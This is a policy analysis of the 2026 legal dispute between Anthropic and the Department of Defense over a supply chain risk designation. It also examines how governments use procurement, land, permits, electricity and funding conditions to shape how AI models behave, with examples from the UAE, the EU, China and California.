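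Katsas agreed with Anthropic that the First Amendment protected its advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a $200 million agreement and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The department acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements" but read it as mainly about the refusal. He also rejected the due process claim, because the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. Henderson did not reach the First Amendment question.

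Katsas and Lin used the same kind of argument to reach opposite conclusions about the cause of Anthropic's exclusion. Katsas reasoned that it must have been the refusal, because years of advocacy had brought no punishment. Since Anthropic had also set usage limits for years without being punished, Lin reasoned that the cause must have been the public quarrel. The timing cannot show which of them is right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a final refusal and a public criticism.

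Two days before that statement, Hegseth threatened to make the designation if Anthropic refused the contract term, which gives some support to Katsas's view. The breadth of the response gives some support to Lin's, because the department did not need to forbid its contractors all business with Anthropic if it only wanted a dependable supplier. Most plausibly, Anthropic lost its military work because it refused the term, and the punishment was so broad because officials were angry at its public stance.

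The courts also disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, while Lin also considered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. But they still disagree, because Lin found that the section 3252 designation was also retaliation.

### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In the petition, Anthropic also called the secretary's power under the ruling "virtually unchecked", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

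The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the court is willing to overrule its own panels on questions of executive power.

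In the California case, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and the government appealed it to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal does not cover Lin's final judgment of August.

For now, the two rulings let the department use section 4713 to keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin ruled against Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's wider ban, so GSA could expand its agreement with Anthropic in October while the military exclusion remained in force.

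### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The documented losses are much smaller than those Anthropic feared. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubt or alarm. Defence contractors began to assess whether to stop relying on Claude, and many looked for ways to do so.

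Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent. It put its total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". The company made these forecasts for a lawsuit, and they cannot be tested because Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures after a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures.

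Trade associations told the court that the exclusion had also harmed their members, who had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some needed to re-engineer products that contained Claude. The associations also feared that the government could treat their members the same way without any prior findings. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

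A developer considering whether to refuse a government term will probably care more about the speed of these events than about the final judgments. Agencies cut Anthropic off within hours or days, while a court took four weeks to intervene and six months to reach a final ruling. A large company with many private customers could survive that wait, but a start-up whose main customer is a defence contractor might not.

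### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. OpenAI granted the permission Anthropic had withheld, but says it kept control of the cloud and the safeguards. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was hardly a neutral judge, since he was writing about a rival on the day his own company was excluded.

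On its published terms, OpenAI has more practical control over military use than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. Anthropic could neither monitor nor change the model after handing it over, so it relied on the customer's promise. OpenAI made a broader promise to the customer but kept control of the system. If the department mainly worried that a supplier might interrupt an operation, OpenAI's arrangement seems to create that risk more directly.

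The department could answer that OpenAI has at least agreed that the law is the only limit, so the department would have grounds to complain if a filter blocked a lawful operation. Its choice of OpenAI over Anthropic suggests that officials cared at least as much about who decides how the models are used as about the technical risk.

Google and xAI also have agreements with the department, but less is known about the terms they accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. He did not name the vendors, and Lin's account of the facts does not include the wording of Google's or xAI's terms. His remark is good evidence that the department had other willing vendors, but not that each of them gave up the same protections.

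If a model refused a soldier's lawful request under one of these agreements, the department would have to accept the refusal, ask for a version that doesn't refuse such requests, or treat the refusal as a supply chain risk. Anthropic in effect provided the CDC with a version that lacked such a refusal.

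## Permits, land, electricity and public computing as bargaining tools

The military agreement that Anthropic lost was worth at most $200 million over two years. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported 2026 capital spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to as much as $740 billion. At that rate, the four companies spend $200 million about every two and a half hours, much of it on data centres and their chips.

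A company of that size can easily do without one government contract, but it cannot run a data centre without electricity, so infrastructure leverage, or bargaining over such necessities, could be a much stronger tool than a procurement condition. Governments have mostly used it to get new power plants, protect household electricity bills and promote domestic chips. There is no publicly documented case of a government granting or withholding a permit, site or power supply to change a model's values, and the closest parallel is in Abu Dhabi.

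### Who controls what a data centre needs

In the United States, no single official can approve or block a large data centre.

| What the project needs | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|
| Environmental review under federal law | A federal agency, if the project uses federal land, needs a federal permit or depends heavily on federal money |
| Air permit for gas turbines and backup generators | Usually a state or local agency that applies the federal Clean Air Act |
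| Permit to fill wetlands or streams | The US Army Corps of Engineers |
| Private land | Local zoning authorities |
| Federal land | The department that manages it, such as Energy, Interior or Defense |
| Grid connection and power supply | The local utility and the state's utility commission; regional grid operators and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for interstate transmission |
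| Licence for a commercial reactor | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

A data centre on private land that avoids wetlands and buys its power from the local utility may need very little from the federal government. A county board or a state air regulator can do more to obstruct it. The best-known dispute over an air permit, about the gas turbines that xAI ran at its Memphis data centre, concerned pollution, not Grok's answers.

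Delay alone can be expensive. Suppose a company has spent $20 billion, financed at 8 per cent a year, on a campus that lacks only a grid connection. Each year of waiting costs $1.6 billion in financing, eight times the value of the defence agreement, while the chips lose value.

The company that trains a model often uses data centres owned by other companies. Anthropic, for example, gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. An official who delayed an Amazon data centre to punish Anthropic would also hurt Amazon and its other customers.

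### The model-testing terms that lasted six months

The federal government has attached conditions about AI models to the use of its land once, through Executive Order 14141. President Biden signed it on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease for "frontier" data centres, which can train models at or near the state of the art.

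Several of the lease terms concerned the models themselves. The data centre's owner or operator had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body that the Trump administration later renamed. The memorandum was meant to facilitate research and evaluations so that the institute could assess "national-security or other significant risks". It covered every model developed, modified, run or stored at the site, so it would have applied even to a model that a company trained in Texas and only served to customers from a federal site in Idaho.

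The leaseholder also had to follow security standards to protect model weights from theft. It had to cooperate in regular assessments of the models' implications for national security and, where appropriate, commit to giving the government access to the models for national security work, on terms at least as good as the market rate. Biden's order did not settle whether the developer's usage policy would apply to that work, the question that later divided Anthropic and the Department of Defense.

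None of these terms specified how a developer's model should behave. The institute could test a model, but the order set no pass mark and gave the institute no power to demand changes. Testing can still affect alignment choices. A developer that expects government scientists to check whether its model helps people make biological weapons has a good reason to train it to refuse. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to voluntary testing by the institute, so for them the lease would mostly have made that testing mandatory.

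The phrase "other significant risks" was the most open to political use, because one administration could have read it to include discriminatory answers and the next to include "woke" ones. It was never tested, because President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before the Energy Department had invited bids for any of its sites.

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14318, Federal Register, 2025) replaced an earlier order. It covers private as well as federal land and aims mainly to speed up construction.

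| Subject | Order 14141 (January 2025) | Order 14318 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Security of model weights | Federal standards and guidelines | None |
| Government access to models | Commitment to supply them for national security, where appropriate | None |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched to the data centre's use hour by hour | Faster treatment for gas, coal, nuclear and other sources that can run on demand |
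| Money | Leaseholder pays all costs | Possible loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Who qualifies | Winners of a competition with published criteria | Projects above a size or spending threshold, those that protect national security, and any others that one of four cabinet secretaries designates |

Trump signed Order 14318, which lists what data centre builders want from the government, on the same day as the order on ideological neutrality, which defines "woke AI". He attached the neutrality condition only to purchases. This is good evidence that using permits to enforce neutrality was not part of the published plan, but weaker evidence about what officials might ask for in private.

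Order 14318 weakens the government's bargaining power in some ways and strengthens it in others. It tells agencies to create more categorical exclusions, which exempt whole types of project from detailed environmental review, and to consider a nationwide permit for work in wetlands. A builder that qualifies for a standard exemption has less to fear from an individual official. But the order also gives officials new favours to grant. A secretary can designate a project as qualifying even if it misses the thresholds, and the Commerce Department has a say in which companies receive federal land. Neither power comes with criteria that would stop an official from considering whether the president disliked what a company's chatbot said.

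### What the Energy Department asks of its tenants

The Energy Department chose four sites with a nuclear history: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. It invited proposals for them between September and October 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, the tenant takes the land "as is, where is", builds and runs everything on it, arranges its own grid connection and removes the installation at the end. The tenant must still obtain the usual federal permits.

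Holland & Knight (2025) report that the U.S. Department of Energy is providing no funding for the Idaho site, where about 44,000 acres are on offer, and expects rent mainly in cash. The department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* gives priority to proposals that combine a data centre with new kinds of power generation or storage. At Paducah, the department said it would judge bids on technological readiness, finances and plans for getting permits, according to its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. None of these criteria concerns a model's answers or refusals.

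The neutrality order does not cover these solicitations because, as Perkins Coie points out, the department is not buying goods or services through them. A tenant could run a partisan chatbot at Oak Ridge without breaching the Unbiased AI Principles, as long as no federal agency bought it.

The companies chosen so far are also awkward targets for anyone who wants to influence models, because none of them develops a leading language model. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy chose the investment company Brookfield to develop the Paducah campus and NextEra Energy to build its power supply. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion, 500 times the ceiling of Anthropic's defence agreement. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of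 the department that maintains nuclear weapons, picked the engineering contractor Amentum. To influence a model, the government would have to write a condition into the lease and make the leaseholder pass it on to whichever developer rents the computers.

The Savannah River terms are still open. Amentum has won only the right to negotiate, which NNSA (2026) says "does not constitute a final lease award". The lease will be phased, so officials may have several chances to ask for new terms. The published solicitations show what the department wanted from bidders at the start, but the final agreement may contain terms that nobody outside the talks has seen.

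### Electricity comes with conditions about electricity

The department says both projects are consistent with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise that new data centres will not raise other customers' bills. At Paducah, NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for a campus that needs 1.8 gigawatts. The surplus would go to the regional grid. Amentum's 1-gigawatt data centre would have about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, first from gas and later from nuclear reactors.

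The pledge shows how a government can use infrastructure to get promises without passing a law. An official could ask for a similar pledge about neutral chatbots, and a company waiting for land might find it hard to refuse. The official would find it harder to check that the company kept this pledge than to check that a power plant exists, because a developer can change a model's system prompt the day after signing.

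The federal government has less control over the grid than over its own land. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting large users of electricity. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules or propose new ones within 60 days. The orders cover how operators study requests, who pays for new lines, how data centres can share a site with a power plant, and what service to offer customers that can cut their demand at busy times. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) says the administration got less than it had wanted, although the outcome put the operators on a "short leash".

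A FERC ruling that October suggests how regulators would treat a condition about model values. PJM, which runs the grid in a region that includes northern Virginia's data centres, had proposed to cut power to large new users during a shortage if they had not brought generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM's rule at least addressed a real problem on the grid. A rule that gave slower connections to companies with "woke" chatbots would have nothing to do with the electricity supply, so it would be much harder to defend as fair treatment between customers.

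The operators have since filed new proposals. PJM wants to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). If that works, it would be harder to delay a company without explanation, because the company could see when its review was overdue.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

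The federal government has also used infrastructure money to influence states' own laws about how AI should behave. Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that it considers onerous, including laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. As far as the law allows, states with such laws are to lose whatever remains of their share of a $42 billion federal broadband programme after they have paid to build their networks. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.

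The order singles out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and states that it could force models to give false answers. Suppose the law led a developer to adjust a hiring model so that it rejects fewer applicants from one ethnic group. If Colorado weakened the law to protect its broadband funding, the developer would have one less reason to keep the adjustment. The federal government would have influenced the model's values without dealing with the developer.

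This influence is indirect. A state can keep its law and give up the money, or challenge the condition in court, and a developer may keep the adjustment for other reasons. The order also asks for a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for the states' rules on child safety, most of their rules on data centre infrastructure and their own purchases of AI. A state could therefore still set conditions when it buys AI or hosts data centres.

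### A bill to stop building until AI safety laws exist

The clearest attempt to tie construction to model safety comes from the left. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would stop companies from building and upgrading AI data centres. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the ban would last until Congress required the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they were "safe and effective" and did not threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to protect workers, electricity customers and the environment, and then expressly end the ban.

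Requiring federal approval before release would give officials far more power over models than any procurement condition. To decide whether a model threatens civil rights, an official would have to judge how it treats race, sex and politics. The bill would leave the details to a later law, so its supporters could back the ban without agreeing on what makes a model safe.

The ban itself would put pressure on Congress and the industry as a whole. No developer could get its own data centre exempted by changing its model, so officials could not use the ban to reward one company and punish another. To stop companies from building elsewhere, Sanders's bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

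The Associated Press report in WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez still introduced the House version in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). By March, *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce federal AI data center moratorium bill* had reported similar proposals in at least 12 states. These proposals would pause building, but they are not necessarily about AI safety, since many people object to data centres because of their water use, noise or effect on electricity bills.

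### Why officials may not have used the threat

None of the administration's known threats or measures in its dispute with Anthropic concerned electricity or land, even though the dispute was the most likely occasion for American officials to use permits or access to electricity as leverage. Officials may have had quicker tools, since agencies could cancel a contract in hours. They also had few infrastructure decisions they could use to pressure a company that rents so much of its computing power.

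Divided authority makes such a threat hard to carry out. At Paducah, the Energy Department owns the land, but a local cooperative will supply the electricity, and Kentucky's Public Service Commission has to approve the power agreement. The partners expect to finish construction in 2031, more than two years after Trump's term ends. If a developer changed its model to please the current administration, the next administration could want the opposite before the campus was complete.

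Private utilities can delay a project for their own reasons. Utility Dive (2026) reports that Microsoft is disputing the terms for its planned data centres in Wisconsin, and that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood has accused the utility ComEd of using its monopoly power to block a project in Illinois. Utilities earn money by selling electricity and have little interest in a chatbot's political leanings. An official who wanted to threaten to withhold a grid connection would have to persuade the utility or its regulator to cooperate.

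A company can also challenge a refusal in court, where the agency must usually give reasons that relate to the law it is applying. The constitutional limits on permit conditions also protect the company. But courts can review a written refusal more easily than a delayed application, and a company that sues its regulator may need that regulator's approval for its next project.

The threat is weaker still before a company builds, because it can choose another site. The Energy Department considered 16 sites before choosing four, and many states compete for data centres. Once a company has built, however, it cannot move its substations and cooling plants. Economists who study foreign investment call this an obsolescing bargain, in which power shifts from the company to the host after the company has spent its money. An official who wanted to influence a model would therefore have the most leverage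 when a campus was half-finished and still needed a permit.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt the administration, which has promised cheaper electricity, construction jobs and victory in an AI race with China. Each blocked data centre makes those promises harder to keep, so a threat to stop a $100 billion project over a chatbot's tone might not be believable.

An unspoken threat could still work, because a company might act on it without being sure it was real. After seeing how quickly agencies dropped Anthropic, a company applying for federal land or a loan guarantee might make its chatbot more cautious to reduce the risk of rejection, without any official demanding it. The company would have no reason to announce the change. The lack of a documented case is therefore fairly good evidence against an open policy of trading permits for model values, but weak evidence against self-censorship.

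### The Emirati version of ChatGPT

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is OpenAI's customer, host and investor, and it wants a chatbot that reflects its politics. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a data centre partnership under which the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. G42, an Emirati AI company, plans to build Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster within a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in October that the first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026.

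In February 2026, Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 were developing a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

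OpenAI would adjust its existing model through post-training, because training a new one from scratch would cost too much. The adjusted model would be separate from the global ChatGPT, which people in the UAE could still use. In the global version, OpenAI plans to withhold content that Emirati law prohibits and tell users that it has done so.

OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* limits such changes. Local adaptation may affect a model's language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

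The UAE bans political parties. Suppose an Emirati civil servant asks the government's chatbot whether the country should allow them. Under OpenAI's limits, the chatbot could answer deferentially in Emirati Arabic, and it could omit arguments that the law forbids if it disclosed the omission. But it could not present the monarchy's reasons for the ban as the whole debate. A chatbot that followed the monarchy's political line would do roughly that, so either the UAE would have to give up its hope for such a chatbot or OpenAI would have to relax its rule.

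What OpenAI's rules allow may depend on who gives the instruction. If the Emirati government counted as an ordinary business customer under the Model Spec, it could override the default of objectivity and tell its own chatbot to defend official policy. OpenAI's localisation rules seem to forbid the company from building the same slant into the model. A civil servant using the chatbot could get the same answer either way, but the government would be responsible for the slant in the first case and OpenAI in the second.

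Albergotti does not report that the UAE made the special version a condition of the data centre deal, but the two projects involve the same companies. OpenAI also has financial reasons to keep the Emirati government happy. MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes further agreements in the autumn of 2026 and reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. But the special version could also be the result of an ordinary sale, since governments commonly ask suppliers to adapt products to local needs.

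The UAE also has less leverage as a host than it appears to. G42 is building the campus, so it would be left with expensive empty buildings if OpenAI withdrew. The chips come from American companies and need US export approval, which gives the US government influence over the project too. The UAE's best alternative is to use the models it has spent years developing, but Albergotti notes that they cannot match the leading American and Chinese ones. Each side needs something from the other, which makes a secret trade possible but not necessarily likely.

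To settle the matter, someone would have to publish the agreements or test the Emirati chatbot against the global one. If the two gave different facts about Emirati politics without notifying the user, OpenAI would have broken its own rules. Even that would not prove that OpenAI changed the chatbot in exchange for the data centre.

### European supercomputers and Chinese electricity

The European Union and its partner countries own some of the world's fastest supercomputers, which provide computing power that smaller developers need. EuroHPC, the public body that runs them, offers time on the machines to researchers and companies, and many start-ups and small firms can use them for free. Applicants generally have to be based in a participating country and propose a suitable research or innovation project.

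The EU attaches some values to the use of its supercomputers. When it opened them more widely to AI start-ups in 2024, the regulation's stated purpose was European leadership in "trustworthy artificial intelligence". In EU policy that phrase covers safety, transparency, diversity and non-discrimination, and the last two are close to concepts that Trump's neutrality order treats as ideological. A start-up that wanted to train a deliberately offensive chatbot would probably struggle to describe it as trustworthy. But the access terms do not prescribe answers to political questions, and EU law already regulates many of the same risks for every company that sells AI in Europe. The supercomputers add little pressure beyond that, and the largest developers do not need them.

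China offers data centres cheap electricity based on the chips they use, not on what their models output. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips, such as Nvidia's, did not qualify. Technology companies had complained that domestic chips used more electricity for the same work, so the discount offset the higher cost of using the chips the government preferred.

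An inspector can check that condition by looking at the server racks, and a company cannot swap thousands of chips overnight. Local officials would find it much harder to monitor a model's political answers, and they don't need to, because Chinese regulators already control those answers directly when they approve a model for public release.

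## How one buyer's condition reaches the model everyone uses

By building a separate ChatGPT for the Emirati government, OpenAI could satisfy that buyer without changing everyone else's chatbot. A developer can also refuse a government's demand and lose the business, or change its general model, which gives users in other countries the behaviour that one government asked for.

### A rule for the developer's choice

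Suppose the developer cares only about money. If it refuses, it loses the government's revenue, R (strictly, the profit on it), and suffers any further penalty, P, such as the loss of private customers who also work for the government. Building and maintaining a separate version costs S. Changing the general model costs L, the business the developer loses elsewhere because other customers preferred the old behaviour. The developer picks the cheapest response:

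min(R + P, S, L)

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | Refuse (R + P) | Separate version (S) | Change the general model (L) | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $30 million contract and no penalty | 30 | 60 | 200 | Refuse |
| The same contract and a $1 billion penalty | 1,030 | 60 | 200 | Separate version |
| No penalty, but a separate version is expensive | 30 | 300 | 200 | Refuse |
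| A $1 billion penalty and an expensive separate version | 1,030 | 300 | 200 | Change the general model |

When a separate version is expensive and there is no penalty for refusing, the government would have to offer a contract worth more than $200 million to get the developer to change its general model. If the government also threatens exclusion, a $30 million contract can be enough. The threat doesn't have to be very credible. If the developer sees a 17 per cent chance of losing the $1 billion, refusing has an expected cost of $200 million, including the lost contract, which is as much as changing the model would cost.

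The penalty affects only the cost of refusing. Once refusal is too expensive, the developer compares S with L, so the cost of a separate version largely determines whether the public gets the new behaviour.

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense gives a rough idea of how large P can be. The company's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while it forecast losses of "multiple billions" for 2026 if all the government's measures stood. Part of the forecast loss came from other companies' decisions. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) explains that defence contractors had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's product in their military work.

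Yet Anthropic refused. The department wanted a contract term that would have required almost no engineering, so a developer that cared only about money would probably have accepted. Anthropic may have expected a court to step in, or feared losing staff and customers if it agreed. It also plainly cared about the two limits. A developer's convictions can outweigh a large penalty for refusing.

L can also be negative. Hall and his coauthors found that most users trust a more neutral chatbot. If that is right, the developer gains by changing the general model and would have had reason to do so even without a government contract.

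### What makes a separate version cheap or expensive

The cheapest way to make a separate version is for the developer or a reseller to write and test a system prompt for the agency's copy. If that costs $1 million instead of $60 million, complying is cheaper than giving up the $30 million contract, even without a penalty, and the public product stays the same. A system prompt could probably handle most of what GSA now asks about neutral answers.

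Prompts are less reliable when the buyer wants the model to stop doing something it learned in training. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models for customers who needed more than new instructions. According to *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic designed them around feedback from government users. The models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at the languages and dialects that matter to intelligence work. Only users in classified settings have access to them.

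Anthropic therefore already maintains models with different dispositions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to its "mainline, general-access" models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. This makes it harder for a large developer to argue that a separate government version is impossible. But Claude Gov served agencies with large budgets and unusual needs, so a town council that wanted its own version of Claude could not expect the same treatment.

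A developer that retrains a version of its model for a government must also repeat the extra training and tests each time it releases a new general model, or leave officials on the older version. The government version has fewer users, so its faults take longer to find.

New techniques could reduce this cost. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in a Llama model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, a measure based on that direction ranks them correctly about 94.5 per cent of the time. Tam shifted the model's output by strengthening or removing that direction as the model wrote. If the method worked on a leading model, a developer could adjust a government copy without retraining it. However, recognising how politicians tweet is much easier than making a model fair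 on tax or abortion, and the model Tam used is small, with only 8 billion parameters.

Developers have other reasons to avoid keeping two sets of values. Their staff would have to write, test and defend both, and a journalist could put the same question to both versions and publish the difference. If a condition hardly bothers other customers, it is simpler to change the general model, so mild conditions are the most likely to reach everyone. A demand that models state their uncertainty more clearly could spread without any threat, while a demand to praise the president would probably stay in a government copy unless the penalty was severe and a separate version very expensive.

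Resellers can add to the pressure on a developer. A small company that adds a document tool to someone else's model may earn most of its income from one agency, so it can't afford to refuse the agency's conditions. It can't retrain the model, but it can write a prompt, switch to another developer's model or ask its current developer for a change. One request means little to a large developer, but if fifty resellers pass on the same clause, the developer risks losing all fifty as customers. Broad flow-down terms like the Energy Department's increase this pressure, while GSA's narrower October clause reduces it.

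A reseller can also spread a condition without any change to the developer's general model. If the reseller sells one product to agencies and private firms, it may use the government's system prompt for all of them to avoid maintaining two. Its private customers would then also get the government's preferred behaviour.

### California as a second buyer

California wants different things from its suppliers than the federal government does. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* on 30 March 2026, four days after Judge Lin first blocked the federal measures against Anthropic. In it, he described public procurement as one of the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior". Trump's neutrality order, by contrast, professed reluctance to interfere with the private market.

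Newsom gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for vendors. A company would "attest to and explain" its safeguards against:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material;
- models that "display harmful bias", or a lack of governance to reduce the risk of it;
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, and protections against unlawful discrimination and surveillance.

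Newsom did not define harmful bias or set a test for it. A vendor would describe its own policies, much as federal vendors do under OMB's memo. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls his order legally modest, but notes that a company could be liable for false claims if it misrepresented its safeguards. Akin Gump adds that Newsom did not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts.

He also asked officials how the state could avoid contracting with entities that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Requiring a court finding would give a vendor more protection than Anthropic had when federal agencies dropped it within days.

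The order responds most directly to the Anthropic dispute by requiring California's chief information security officer to review any new federal supply chain designation. If the officer finds it improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can keep buying from the company. DLA Piper (2026) notes that this duty is ongoing and has no deadline. Because the requirement covers only new designations, it leaves out Anthropic's, which Hegseth had already formally made on 3 March. However, the officer can also review other federal procurement changes that may improperly restrict what the state buys.

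A state that promises to keep buying reduces P, but only by the value of its own purchases. It can't restore the business a developer loses when a defence contractor drops it. Federal funding may limit the promise further. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) warns that the state could face a constitutional challenge if it reaches a different conclusion from the federal government on a contract that involves federal funds. California's health care department already uses Claude for work that supports Medicaid, which the federal government partly funds.

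### What California has done since March

The state's largest step as a buyer was to buy Claude. In *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (29 June 2026), the Governor of California offered Claude to every state agency, city and county at half price, with free training. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) lists uses ranging from finding flaws in state software to shortening waits at the Department of Motor Vehicles.

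The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) describes the deal as the first major agreement to come from the March order. But Newsom announced the deal a month before the recommendations on certification were due, so it is weak evidence of what the state will demand on bias. Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, said the federal designation "just didn't come up" in the negotiations.

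By the autumn, Newsom was paying more attention to safety. He signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a framework for independent organisations to audit AI systems. Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom told officials to publish criteria for these organisations by May 2027, and asked whether the state should place auditors inside large AI companies and require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. He mentioned the March order but set no new task on harmful bias. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards.

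California's later work relies mainly on regulation, so a developer can't avoid it by declining to sell to the state. It could change models more than the planned certifications would, but mainly in how they handle dangerous capabilities and loss of control, where California's demands don't obviously conflict with federal neutrality terms.

### Whether one model can satisfy both governments

A single model can probably meet both the federal and California requirements as currently worded. If it answers factual questions accurately, treats people of different races alike and argues each party's case equally well, neither government should have much to object to. A developer can document its bias tests for the federal government and use many of the same documents to explain its safeguards to California.

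The harder cases arise when the two governments disagree about what equal treatment means. Suppose a California agency uses a model to score job applications, and the model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, most of whom are women. A state official could call this harmful bias and expect the developer to reduce it. If the developer retrains the model to ignore the gaps, a federal official could object that the change makes accurate scores less accurate for the sake of DEI. Trump made a similar complaint about Colorado's discrimination law in his December 2025 order. The developer may not be able to hide the change from federal agencies, because OMB's memo lets them ask what a vendor has altered for another government.

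A system prompt would avoid most of this conflict. The California agency could tell its copy of the model to disregard employment gaps, a federal agency could omit that instruction, and the same trained model could serve both. This would fail if one government required a trained disposition that the other forbade, but neither California's order nor GSA's clause goes that far.

Anthropic has sold Claude across both the federal and California governments since GSA expanded its agreement in October. So far, their demands have not forced the company to choose between them, but no federal neutrality complaint has yet tested California's bias certifications.

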